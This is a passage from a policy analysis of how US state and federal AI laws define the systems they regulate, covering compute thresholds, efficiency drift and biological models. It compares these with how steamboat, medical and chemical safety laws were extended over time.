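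The sponsors' public statements suggest that they intend much of this breadth. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes the aim as preventing companies from building machines that humans can't control. The bill would also pause the development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. On this view, a frontier model that automates AI research is itself the hazard, and the definition is meant to cover it. Schuett's test partly supports the sponsors, because it measures over-inclusion against the law's own objective.

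This answer works better for frontier models than for the other systems the wording could cover. For example, software that automatically tries different settings for a spam filter also automates a small part of AI development. A court might read "automate" as automating the whole research process, but developers would have to guess, and the bill carries sentences of up to twenty years in some cases. Reason adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The Supreme Court's warning about laws that leave people guessing is especially relevant to a criminal offence.

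In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. Casar would need to define the term, since the September bill uses it once without a definition. Schuett had suggested "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". He doubted that anyone could define general intelligence precisely enough for a law, and recommended defining capabilities that might lead to it, much as the sponsors have tried to do. But his definition would cover a chess program that improves by playing against itself, and he considers game-playing programs a clear example of AI that needs no regulation. Adding a measure of scale to the definition, such as training compute, would exclude both the chess program and the spam filter.

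### How to tell whether a definition is holding

Most of these definitions are too new for anyone to know how well they will last. Five US states passed laws specifically on chatbots in 2025, and the rest of the bills came later. But we can say in advance what evidence would show how well the definitions last.

Precision is the easiest to test. A regulator could give several lawyers the same twenty product descriptions and ask each, separately, which products the definition covers. If they disagree about many ordinary products, the definition is not precise enough. California's definition may already have this problem, given the law firms' warnings about how much it might cover.

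Testing whether a definition covers the right systems requires comparing the systems it covers with those linked to harm. For companion chatbots, lawsuits are a place to start. The Future of Privacy Forum counted thirteen in early 2026, most of them brought by parents whose children had harmed or tried to harm themselves after using a chatbot. A researcher could check which of the three definitions would have covered the product in each case at the time. If many cases involved general assistants sold for work or study, the intent model would miss much of the hazard. Even a few clear misses would be informative, although thirteen cases are too few to give a reliable rate and people sue large companies more readily than small ones.

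A regulator should also use the same comparison to check for over-inclusion. If most products in a random sample of those covered could not plausibly cause the harm, the class would be too broad. A rise in requests for exemptions would be weaker evidence, because companies ask for exemptions from good rules too.

A definition also has to work for products that did not exist when legislators wrote it. The best sign that it does is that regulators can classify new products for several years without changing the text. Only some amendments reveal a fault in the definition. The EU corrected such a fault when it narrowed the term "safety component", but a legislature that adds a reporting duty for the same companies may still be satisfied with how the class is defined.

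A lack of disputes may mean that the definition is clear, or that nobody is enforcing the law. Reports from regulated companies don't cover the systems that a definition misses, because a company that believes its office assistant is outside California's class will not send the state a report. Evidence about those systems has to come from other sources, such as hospitals, coroners, user complaints and court records.

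## Compute and revenue thresholds in frontier model laws

California, New York and Illinois have based their frontier model laws on whether a model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers can calculate this, so the test is clearer than one that depends on whether a chatbot is able to sustain a relationship. However, what a model just below the threshold can do changes from year to year.

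### Three states with one definition

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, classifies models first and then companies. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a "foundation model", or general-purpose model, trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes the developer makes afterwards.

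A company that has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing these risks, and report to the state on the risks of using their models internally. A start-up with a huge model and little income is therefore still covered, but has fewer duties.

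New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois law use the same two figures (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois law, signed on 6 July 2026, also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and Illinois is the first state to do so, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The rules have spread to more states, but neither later law covers a class of AI system that California's law left out.

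The companies covered today include Anthropic and OpenAI, which are both subject to the Illinois law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations. Outsiders can't easily compile a full list, because developers often keep their compute figures private. New York will publish the names of large developers that file a required disclosure statement, which should help. Companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The same seems to be true in California, where a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, computing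 power on the scale of 10^26 operations.

None of the three states has expressly given an agency the power to change the figures, whereas British ministers can change definitions in the Online Safety Act. State agencies review the law and make recommendations, and the legislature decides.

| State | Who recommends changes | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| California | Department of Technology | 1 January 2027 |
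| New York | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | From January 2028 |
| Illinois | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | 1 January 2029 |

The Illinois date comes from the Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three reviews are annual. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also allows New York's office to make rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements, which would add to the duties of companies already covered.

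### SB 1047 and the clauses that legislators removed

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the Washington University Law Review, explains why this two-part test would have worked less well over time. In 2024 the two thresholds picked out roughly the same models. But the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, projected that the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. At that price, such a model would still have met the compute threshold but not the cost threshold, so the bill would not have covered it.

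The bill would have let a state agency change the compute threshold starting in 2027, but not lower the cost threshold. Because a model had to meet both thresholds to be covered, the agency could have exempted some expensive models by raising the compute threshold, but it could not have extended the rules to the growing number of powerful models that cost less than $100 million. A delegated power is of little use for extending rules if it covers only one of two conditions that a model has to meet.

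An early version of the bill also covered any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one above the compute threshold. Technology firms and trade associations objected, and legislators removed the clause by the summer of 2024. The clause would have kept efficient models in scope, but it would have required developers to predict a model's performance before training it and compare the prediction with models that other companies had built. That is much harder than counting operations.

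Newsom warned in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be "equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill covered. The law review note describes an extreme hypothetical case, a model much smaller than OpenAI's GPT-3 that learns only what someone would need to build a weapon. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly 0.3% of the bill's threshold. Nathan Calvin, who advised on the bill, replied that regulators cannot reach very specialised small models whatever the law says. He is probably right about a model trained in secret, but his reply is weaker for a university or company that works openly and publishes its results.

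A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold as SB 1047 and so leaves out the same small models. Its duties are much lighter than those of SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. It also drops SB 1047's cost test, so models don't leave the class as computing gets cheaper. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be necessary.

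New York also dropped a provision for efficient models. The RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it covered models made by "knowledge distillation", or training one model on the outputs of another, if the original was a frontier model and the computing for the new one cost more than $5 million (Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). The amended text has no such clause. It also replaces a test of the developer's spending on compute with California's revenue test (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Matching California makes compliance simpler for companies, but it left New York with a narrower class than its legislators had first chosen.

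### Why a fixed line drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training compute by improving their algorithms and, perhaps more importantly, their data. Capabilities that only models above the compute threshold have today will therefore appear later in models below it.

If a capability needs *C* operations today and the compute required falls by a factor of *r* each year, the requirement drops below a threshold of *T* operations after log(*C*/*T*) / log(*r*) years. For example, a requirement of 10^27 operations reaches a threshold of 10^26 in about 2.1 years if it falls threefold each year.

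A threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability may be an underestimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho reviewed the published estimates. His best guess was a tenfold fall each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, the capability crosses the threshold in one year.

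| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years from 10^27 to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 2-fold | 3.3 |
| A 2024 study | 2.83-fold | 2.2 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 1.0 |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50-fold | 0.6 |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 0.6 |

The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The analysis identifies the models that reached each of a series of capability levels with record low compute, and measures how fast the record fell. This is close to what a legislator needs to know, which is how soon a developer below the threshold can match what once required a model above it. But such calculations often rest on a handful of models, and Ho mentions that the same general method has occasionally produced absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a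 year.

The drift could also be slower for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes in how developers build and train language models, both of which help more at larger scales. If so, part of the measured progress is available only to developers who already have a lot of compute. However, the experiments used at most 10^18 operations, so they are weak evidence about models near 10^26.

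Even at Epoch AI's low estimate, the compute needed to reach a given capability would fall by a factor of ten in a little more than three years. California's yearly review could keep up with that. At Epoch AI's best guess, the threshold would become ten times too high between one annual report and the next. To keep covering models as capable as those trained with 10^26 operations today, the state would have to lower its threshold to 10^25 in a year and 10^24 in two, and the legislature would have to pass a bill each time.

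SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to recommend updates that keep the definition on models "at the frontier" of AI development. The compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If that continues, a model trained with 10^26 operations will be far behind the frontier by 2028, and an official who followed the instruction literally might recommend raising the threshold. That makes sense for monitoring the newest capabilities, but less sense for preventing mass casualties, because a model that can help make a weapon doesn't become safer when a better model appears, unless defences have improved in the meantime.

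Distillation can take a model below the threshold much faster. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from, with about 3% of the training compute. If the same ratio held for a frontier model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the copy would need 6 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold. The ratio may well be worse for today's models, which are far larger and do more. But the three state definitions don't mention the compute used to train a "teacher" model, so that compute probably doesn't count toward the distilled copy's total.

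The remaining cause of drift is computing at the time of use. A model can often do better if it reasons for longer or produces many answers and picks the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that would need 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that makes up the difference with more computing during use. Ansari found that the thresholds in the EU, the revoked US executive order of 2023 and the UK's emerging code all leave out this kind of computing. So do the state definitions, which count the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason but not the reasoning itself.

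*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends that any measure of a model's performance include the computing done when the model is used. Such a measure would be more accurate, but a developer can't know before release how much computing its customers will buy, and two customers may use very different amounts with the same model. A law that used this measure would lose much of what makes a compute threshold attractive.

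There is also a limit to how far lawmakers can lower a compute threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if efficiency keeps improving, people will eventually be able to train catastrophically dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. If a single consumer graphics card were enough, a threshold low enough to cover those models would also cover hobbyists, and no agency could enforce it.

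### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this but argue that the alternatives are worse as a first step. A developer knows the compute figure long before it has any test results, and data centre operators can sometimes check it. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that give an early answer, are simple to apply and can be verified by outsiders. A compute threshold meets these criteria much better than a capability test does.

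Compute thresholds also spare small developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so a rule based on compute places little burden on the rest of the industry. More companies will be able to carry out these runs as computing gets cheaper, but the revenue test then limits the heavier duties to companies that can afford them.

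The state laws also avoid a problem with thresholds based only on company size, which would cover a large firm that is just experimenting with AI. They cover such a firm only if it trains a model above the compute threshold. But they still require too little of a small company with a very capable model, which has light duties if the model is above the threshold and none if it is below.

How much these errors matter depends on what the law requires of developers. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for AEI, a conservative US think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. If the main duty is to publish a safety plan, covering a harmless model wastes some staff time. Failing to cover a dangerous model is more serious, even when the duties are light.

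A filter is normally followed by a second test. Ansari considers compute thresholds useful for identifying models that deserve a closer look, but insufficient alone, and Bommasani and colleagues reached much the same conclusion. The second test can clear harmless models above the threshold, but it can't find dangerous models below the threshold because nobody examines them.

The EU partly addresses this problem. Its threshold of 10^25 operations is the default test for systemic risk, but the regulator can also consider other criteria, including the model's size, its results in capability tests and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A panel of scientists can alert the regulator to a model that the numerical thresholds miss. The three state laws have no equivalent, although California and Illinois encourage but do not require frontier developers to report serious incidents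 involving their smaller models.

The EU's system also has faults. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out that many language models on the market exceed the threshold of 10^25 operations, while a smaller system built into critical infrastructure may do more damage when it fails. They add that the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so even the extra criteria are a poor fit for an ordinary model that causes harm because so many organisations use it. The threshold is already under scrutiny for revision. Raising it would exempt some of the models that Hacker and colleagues consider wrongly included, but would not bring in the smaller or widely used systems they think the Act shouldcover.

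### Biological models as a candidate class

Another weakness of compute thresholds, according to Bommasani and colleagues, is that models for different kinds of data need very different amounts of compute to train. A threshold chosen for language models may be far too high for models that learn from DNA or protein sequences.

The Biden administration took account of this in its 2023 executive order on AI. Companies had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequence data the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The three states have since adopted only the higher threshold. A federal order of May 2025 on the safety of biological research focused on a later stage and directed officials to revise the framework for screening synthetic DNA orders.

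Evo 2 shows how wide the gap is. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released the model with its partners in 2025. It was trained on DNA from organisms across the tree of life, using roughly 2 × 10^24 operations, about twenty times the executive order's lower threshold and a fiftieth of the states' figure.

Two results from 2025 suggest that such tools deserve attention. Researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. These viruses are harmless to people, and the developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data. A team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI protein design tools could rewrite the sequences of known toxins so that DNA suppliers' screening software often failed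 to recognise them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The team ran its tests on computers and made no toxins.

Neither result shows that an amateur could cause an epidemic. The virus designers were experts with a well-equipped laboratory, and they started from a virus that scientists have studied for decades. But the second result weakens a common argument for leaving biological models unregulated, that DNA suppliers will stop dangerous orders. It shows that the models can make such orders harder to catch, and that suppliers can restore much of their ability to catch them if they are warned in time. A duty to test a model before release and share the results with suppliers would provide that warning.

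Lowering the compute figure in SB 53 would not be enough to cover these models. The law applies only to foundation models, which must be designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model that produces only DNA sequences probably doesn't meet those requirements. Many developers in this field are universities or non-profits with far less than $500 million in revenue, so the heavier duties would not apply to them either. New York also exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. A state that wanted to extend its law to these models would have to write a separate definition, much as Anderljung and colleagues recommended in 2023 for dangerous narrow systems.

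The class would be small, so extending the rules to it would cost less, but a threshold of 10^23 would still include models that help to design medicines or study crops and have little to do with weapons. Training data may be a better guide here than compute. A rule could apply only to models trained on the sequences of viruses that infect people, whatever the models' size. Developers know before training begins what data they will use. However, outsiders would find training data harder to check than compute, and someone could later retrain an openly released model on the virus data it lacked. A legislature would therefore have to decide whether the rule covers only the original developer or also anyone who retrains the model.

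## How extension went in steam vessels, medicines and chemicals

A state that wants to add biological models to its frontier law will need a new definition and another vote. We can't yet learn from AI laws whether legislatures usually hold that second vote, because most of these laws are only a year or two old. Safety laws for steam vessels, medicines and chemicals are much older. In each field, legislators first covered part of the hazard and left out neighbouring classes. They later extended most of the rules, taking from twelve years to more than sixty, but one important extension failed in court in 2025.

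### Steamboats before the Civil War

Boiler explosions on American steamboats killed more than 270 people between 1825 and 1830, in 42 separate accidents, according to *Subchapter M Is The Latest In A Series Of Marine Regulatory Systems* (2018), a history in the river industry trade publication The Waterways Journal. The trip from New Orleans to Louisville had shortened from 25 days to 12, but nobody had made the boilers stronger. Congress asked the Treasury to investigate in 1830 but passed no law for eight years, although explosions killed four of its members in that time. The Waterways Journal attributes the delay mainly to a lack of precedent, since the young federal government had limited powers and had never regulated an industry for public safety. In the spring and early summer of 1838, three disasters killed more than 100 people each, and Congress acted within weeks.

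The law Congress passed that July, the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, applied to any steam vessel that carried goods or passengers. The owner of a ferry between New York and Williamsburgh argued that it could not apply to him, but he lost in *United States v. Jackson*, an 1841 ruling by the District Court for the Southern District of New York. The judge found that Congress had not meant to limit the law to any particular class of steam vessel. He added that an accident could hardly be worse than on a crossing that thousands of people used.

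But the duties were weak. Owners had to arrange an inspection of the hull every year and of the boilers every six months, and to employ "experienced and skilful" engineers. The Act did not define that phrase or set a standard for a sound boiler. The owner asked a federal judge to appoint an inspector, then paid the inspector five dollars for the hull and five for the boilers. Between 1841 and 1848, at least 70 explosions on American vessels killed more than 600 people.

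In August 1852 the U.S. Congress replaced this system with a much stricter one for a smaller class of vessels. Inspectors, who now worked for the government, licensed engineers and pilots and tested each boiler every year, using one and a half times the working pressure for high-pressure boilers. The new rules applied only to steam vessels carrying passengers, so freight steamers were not covered. Ferries did carry passengers, but a separate section excluded them, along with tugs, towing boats and small canal steamers. The lighter duties of 1838 may have continued to apply to ferries, because the new Act amended the old one and repealed only the parts that conflicted with it.

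Steamboat law therefore began with broad coverage and weak duties. When people kept dying, Congress accepted a narrower scope with much stronger duties. It also required inspectors to keep asking people with practical experience about the causes of explosions, the merits of different equipment and whether Congress needed to legislate further. The Treasury Secretary then had to report the answers to Congress with his own recommendations. People who favour starting with one class of AI system recommend much the same procedure.

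### Three extensions in seven years

The first extension came in June 1864, almost twelve years after the 1852 exclusion. It was part of an Act that the U.S. Congress passed mainly to create inspectors' posts in Tennessee and Oregon. Under one section, officials had to read the exclusion as *requiring* inspection of the hulls and boilers of steam ferries, tugs, towing boats and canal boats, provided the law allowed them to engage in interstate or foreign commerce. Another section required their engineers and pilots to hold licences.

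Neither the 1864 Act nor the official historical notes on this extension in the U.S. Code's *Inspection Generally* mention a disaster, though the notes may leave one out. It is also unclear whether the evidence that inspectors had gathered under the 1852 Act persuaded anyone. But the episode at least suggests that legislators can sometimes extend a safety rule in a routine administrative bill, without a scandal.

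Ten months later, in April 1865, a boiler exploded on the steamboat *Sultana* near Memphis. The boat's inspection certificate allowed 376 passengers, but the encyclopedia article *Steamboat Act of 1852* puts the number of people on board at 2,300, many of them Union soldiers recently released from Confederate prisons. More than 1,500 people died.

The narrow law of 1852 covered the *Sultana* because she carried passengers, so extending it to ferries or freight boats could not have saved anyone on board. Whatever made the boiler fail, far fewer people would have died if someone had enforced the passenger limit on her certificate.

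The disaster still helped to extend the law. In July 1866 the U.S. Congress passed the *Act further to provide for the Safety of the Lives of Passengers*, which put freight steamers under the same inspection rules as ferries and tugs. It required barges carrying passengers behind a steamer to have fire buckets, axes and life preservers. It also added requirements for vessels already covered, such as an extra safety valve on each boiler, which the inspector secured against tampering by the crew.

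The notes in the U.S. Code link the *Sultana* to a longer effort that ended in 1871, when Congress passed *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life*. The 1852 law had denied a licence to any steam vessel that carried passengers and did not comply. The 1871 law dropped the words "and carrying passengers", so the general rule applied to steam vessels of every kind, though the duties still varied. Only passenger vessels had to provide life preservers for everyone on board, and small towing boats on rivers did not need to carry a rowing boat. The Act also required captains and chief mates to hold licences, and it let a board of senior inspectors write rules that had the force of law once the Treasury Secretary approved them.

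According to The Waterways Journal, deaths on steamboats fell from one for every 55,174 people carried to one for every 1.7 million within thirty years of the 1852 Act. This is good evidence that steamboats became safer under regulation, but much weaker evidence of how many lives the extensions saved, because the figures don't separate the vessels that the law covered in 1852 from those it covered later. Better engineering may also explain part of the decline.

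### How towing vessels dropped out of the law

The 1871 definition still required a vessel to be powered by steam. That made sense when the main hazard was an exploding boiler, but by 1871 the law also dealt with fires, weak hulls and incompetent officers, none of which depend on how an engine is powered.

Diesel engines later showed the weakness of this test. According to the notes to U.S. Code's *Uninspected Vessels Generally* (2017), steam towing vessels that converted to diesel were no longer subject to detailed federal inspections of their hulls, machinery and equipment. The change was under way by the time of the Motorboat Act of 1940, which kept some lighter federal supervision over such vessels. A converted tug could leave the inspected class while keeping the same crew and doing the same work on the same river. The notes do not suggest that owners converted their tugs to avoid inspection.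 A definition can stop covering what it was meant to cover even if nobody is trying to escape it, as can happen with a compute threshold when developers find more efficient ways to train a model.

Congress extended inspection to vessels with naphtha, gas and electric engines in 1897, passenger-carrying sailing ships and barges in 1898, seagoing barges in 1908, and many tankers and larger seagoing vessels in 1936. According to the U.S. Code's notes, maritime disasters prompted most of these additions, and the result was a "patchwork quilt" of more than seventy classes. In 1983 Congress grouped these into ten categories without changing which vessels needed inspection. It had added four more categories by 1996, but they still left out most diesel tugs.

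According to a 2002 history in Proceedings of the Marine Safety Council, a Coast Guard magazine, the law required full inspection of steam-powered tugs and of seagoing tugs above 300 gross tons. Other towing vessels had to meet essentially the same safety rules as yachts, although their operators needed a special licence.

Officials had known about the gap for decades. In 1968 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recommended that the government consider legislation requiring some form of seaworthiness certificate for towboats outside the inland waterways. It acknowledged that the industry had relatively high accident rates and that earlier attempts to require inspection of towing vessels had failed.

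In September 1993 a towing vessel struck a bridge at Big Bayou Canot, Alabama, and the resulting derailment of Amtrak's Sunset Limited killed 47 people. The House of Representatives passed an inspection requirement for towing vessels the following year, over the industry's objections, but the Senate did not take up the bill. The Coast Guard instead used its existing powers to introduce radar training, better navigation equipment, fire protection and stricter licensing between 1994 and 2001. These rules added duties for a lightly regulated class of vessel without bringing it into the full inspection system.

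The main trade association, the American Waterways Operators, also started a safety programme in 1994 and made it compulsory for members in 1998. Thirteen companies left the association rather than face an audit, Professional Mariner reported. The association could do little about companies that were no longer members. Crew deaths fell from 35 per 100,000 workers in 1997 to 14 in 2000, according to the Coast Guard, but a senior officer conceded that nobody could directly link the improvement to the new measures. *In the Shadow of Tragedy*, by the historian Rust (2014), argues that later accidents showed the programme was inadequate and pushed the industry towards formal inspection.

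Two more bridge collapses followed. In September 2001 a towboat and its barges hit a bridge in Texas, killing eight people according to the Coast Guard's magazine, or five according to the agency's later rule. In May 2002 another towboat hit a highway bridge in Oklahoma, killing fourteen. The trade association, which had fought compulsory inspection in 1994, now asked for it. Its chairman described safety as a moral duty and good business. Members may also have wanted competitors outside the association to bear similar costs, though Professional Mariner does not report that motive. In August 2004 Congress added towing vessels to the list with a single sentence.

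Putting that sentence into effect took much longer. One Coast Guard official thought a final rule could be ready by 2007, but the agency did not publish a proposal until 2011, a year after Congress had ordered it to do so. The U.S. Coast Guard (2016) finally adopted a rule that affected about 5,509 vessels and 1,096 companies. Owners could choose between direct government inspection and a safety management system audited by outside organisations. The Coast Guard estimated annual costs of $41.5 million and annual benefits of $46.4 million, without counting savings from fewer traffic delays. The benefits exceeded the costs only slightly, which helps explain why owners of older boats resisted the rule. The final version exempted existing vessels from several requirements.

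Companies with several vessels then had until July 2022 to obtain certificates for all of them, according to Mondaq's *Subchapter M's Sea Change*. Marine Link's *SubChapter M Towboat Rules Six Years Later* (2024) reported that roughly four-fifths of the towing vessels in service in 2018 had a certificate by late 2024. Some of the others may have been retired. Even so, counting the extension as complete in 2004 overlooks twelve years without a rule and several more before inspectors had certified most of the fleet. Britain's power over AI services, which is still unused, likewise shouldn't be counted as a completed extension.

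### Medicines and medical devices

American drug law started with a small class of products. In 1901 a contaminated diphtheria treatment killed thirteen children in St Louis. A year later Congress required licences for makers of vaccines and similar products, but not for makers of ordinary medicines.

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 covered a much larger class of products, but did not require any check before sale. Campaigners had spent years exposing filthy food and fraudulent remedies, so no single poisoning explains why it passed. The Act banned the interstate sale of adulterated or misbranded food and drugs, and required labels to disclose ingredients such as alcohol and morphine. It did not cover medical devices or cosmetics. Many slimming products were also outside it, because the Act defined drugs partly by their intended use against disease, and obesity did not count as a disease.

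By 1933 reformers had introduced a bill to fill these gaps, but Congress still had not passed it in 1937, when a Tennessee company began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide. The medicine contained an effective antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. No law had required the company to test the product for safety. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" implied that the medicine contained alcohol, which it did not.

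The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required makers of new drugs to submit evidence of safety before selling them. It also extended the bans on adulteration and misbranding to cosmetics and medical devices. As with the *Sultana*, a disaster in a class already covered helped to bring in other classes. The children's deaths helped to pass the bill, although cosmetics and medical devices had not poisoned them. This is a reason to draft extensions before a disaster, because legislators are likely to use whatever text is ready when public anger creates a majority.

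New drugs now needed a safety review, but medical devices still did not. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress made the review stricter by requiring proof that new drugs worked. Devices did not get a comparable system until 1976. It was apparently easier to add duties for drug makers, whom the FDA already supervised, than to extend the existing duties to device makers.

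The FDA tried to narrow the gap by classifying some devices as drugs. In *United States v. Bacto-Unidisk* (1969), the Supreme Court agreed that paper discs used in laboratories to choose an antibiotic were drugs under the 1938 Act, although no patient swallowed or touched them. The ruling allowed the agency to review the discs, but classifying devices as drugs was a clumsy way to regulate heart valves and pacemakers, and each attempt could end in a lawsuit.

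More than two million American women received the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, in the early 1970s. Its manufacturer had not needed the FDA's approval to sell it. Doctors linked the device to serious infections and several deaths, which made the lack of an approval requirement much harder to ignore. In the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, Congress divided devices into three classes by risk and, in principle, required approval before sale for the riskiest.

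Many of those devices avoided full review for years. Products already on the market could stay there until the FDA called for evidence about them, and a new product could use a shorter procedure if it was "substantially equivalent" to an old one. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a full review and 20 on the shorter one, according to the Supreme Court in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). Congress had extended the requirement to devices after 38 years, but the exceptions were so broad that the date of the Act is a poor guide to how many products the FDA examined thoroughly.

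### The laboratory tests that stayed outside

The 1976 law also left a dispute about medical tests. If a company sells a test kit to hospitals, the FDA regulates the kit as a device. A single laboratory designs and performs a laboratory-developed test. From the 1990s the FDA maintained that these tests were devices too, but it generally chose not to enforce the device rules against them.

That was reasonable when most of these tests were simple and served local patients. Later, large laboratories began offering complicated genetic tests nationwide. Two tests for the same disease could come under very different rules because one company sold a kit and the other asked doctors to post it a blood sample, a distinction similar to the one between Grok on X and standalone Grok. The collapse of Theranos, which had given patients unreliable results from its own laboratories, brought the problem wide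 attention in 2015 and 2016 but did not lead to an extension.

Congress considered a bill that would have created a new category for all such tests, but left it out of the spending law it passed in December 2022. The FDA then acted alone, and in May 2024 it issued a rule stating that diagnostic products are devices even when a laboratory makes them. The agency would have phased in enforcement over four years and exempted most tests already in use from full review.

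Laboratories' trade associations sued. They pointed out that a 1988 law already set quality standards for laboratories, and argued that the FDA's requirements would make useful tests more expensive or drive them off the market. On 31 March 2025, about five weeks before the first stage was due, a federal judge in Texas vacated the rule. He held that Congress had given the FDA authority over physical products, but that a laboratory-developed test is a professional service. The FDA did not appeal, and in September it restored the earlier wording.

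The FDA lost because it had no express power to add a class and had to argue that the tests had been within the 1976 definition all along. The judge did not decide whether patients would have been safer under the rule. Arguments like the FDA's have become harder to win since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws. American agencies will have the same difficulty if they try to stretch an AI definition to cover a product its drafters didn't have in mind. British ministers are in a stronger position with chatbots, because Parliament has expressly allowed them to change the relevant definitions.

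### Chemicals already on the market

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required manufacturers to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical, but let about 62,000 chemicals already being sold stay on the market without any review.

The EPA had power over existing chemicals, but it was hard to use. To require tests, the agency had to show that a substance might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies produced it in large quantities and people or the environment were substantially exposed to it. Showing a risk was difficult without the tests. Restricting a substance was harder still. The EPA spent years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos and issued it in 1989, but a federal appeals court overturned most of it in 1991. The Government Accountability Office later found that the agency had required testing of fewer than 200 existing chemicals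 and had restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals under its main power to do so.

Congress changed this in 2016, forty years after the original law. The EPA must now set priorities among existing chemicals and evaluate those that may be dangerous, with at least twenty evaluations under way at a time. Environmental groups had campaigned for the reform for years, and no single disaster prompted it. The chemical industry came to support a federal law partly because states were writing their own rules. As with the towing industry, extending the rules became much easier once the companies concerned preferred it to the alternative.

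The European Community had started with much the same exemption. From 1981, a 1979 directive required companies to notify authorities of new substances, but not of the roughly 100,000 already on the market. A 1993 regulation gave public authorities the task of assessing the most worrying of these, but the assessments were very slow.

REACH, the regulation that the EU adopted in 2006, placed the work on companies instead. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year generally has to register it and supply safety information, or it may not sell it. The deadlines for existing substances depended mainly on volume:

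| Annual volume per company | Registration deadline |
|---|---|
| 1,000 tonnes or more | 30 November 2010 |
| 100 to 1,000 tonnes | 31 May 2013 |
| 1 to 100 tonnes | 31 May 2018 |

Volume is only a stand-in for exposure, and a small amount of a potent poison may matter more than a large amount of something harmless. The regulation partly dealt with this by applying the 2010 deadline to certain especially hazardous substances, including some that cause cancer, at lower volumes.

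By the last deadline, companies had registered more than 21,000 substances, but registration did not show that all of them were safe. Authorities found missing or inadequate data in many of the files, and most polymers, the large molecules that make up plastics, remained exempt. The European and American systems both began by exempting existing chemicals, though American regulators had some power over them from the start. But the EPA had to build a case for each substance before it could act, while under REACH a company that didn't register its product lost the right to sell it.

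### How long the extensions took

The delays below run from the first rule to the law or regulation that extended it, not to the date when companies had to comply. For towing vessels, though, it makes more sense to start around 1940, when steam tugs were converting to diesel.

| First rule | Class left out | Years to extension | Trigger | Result |
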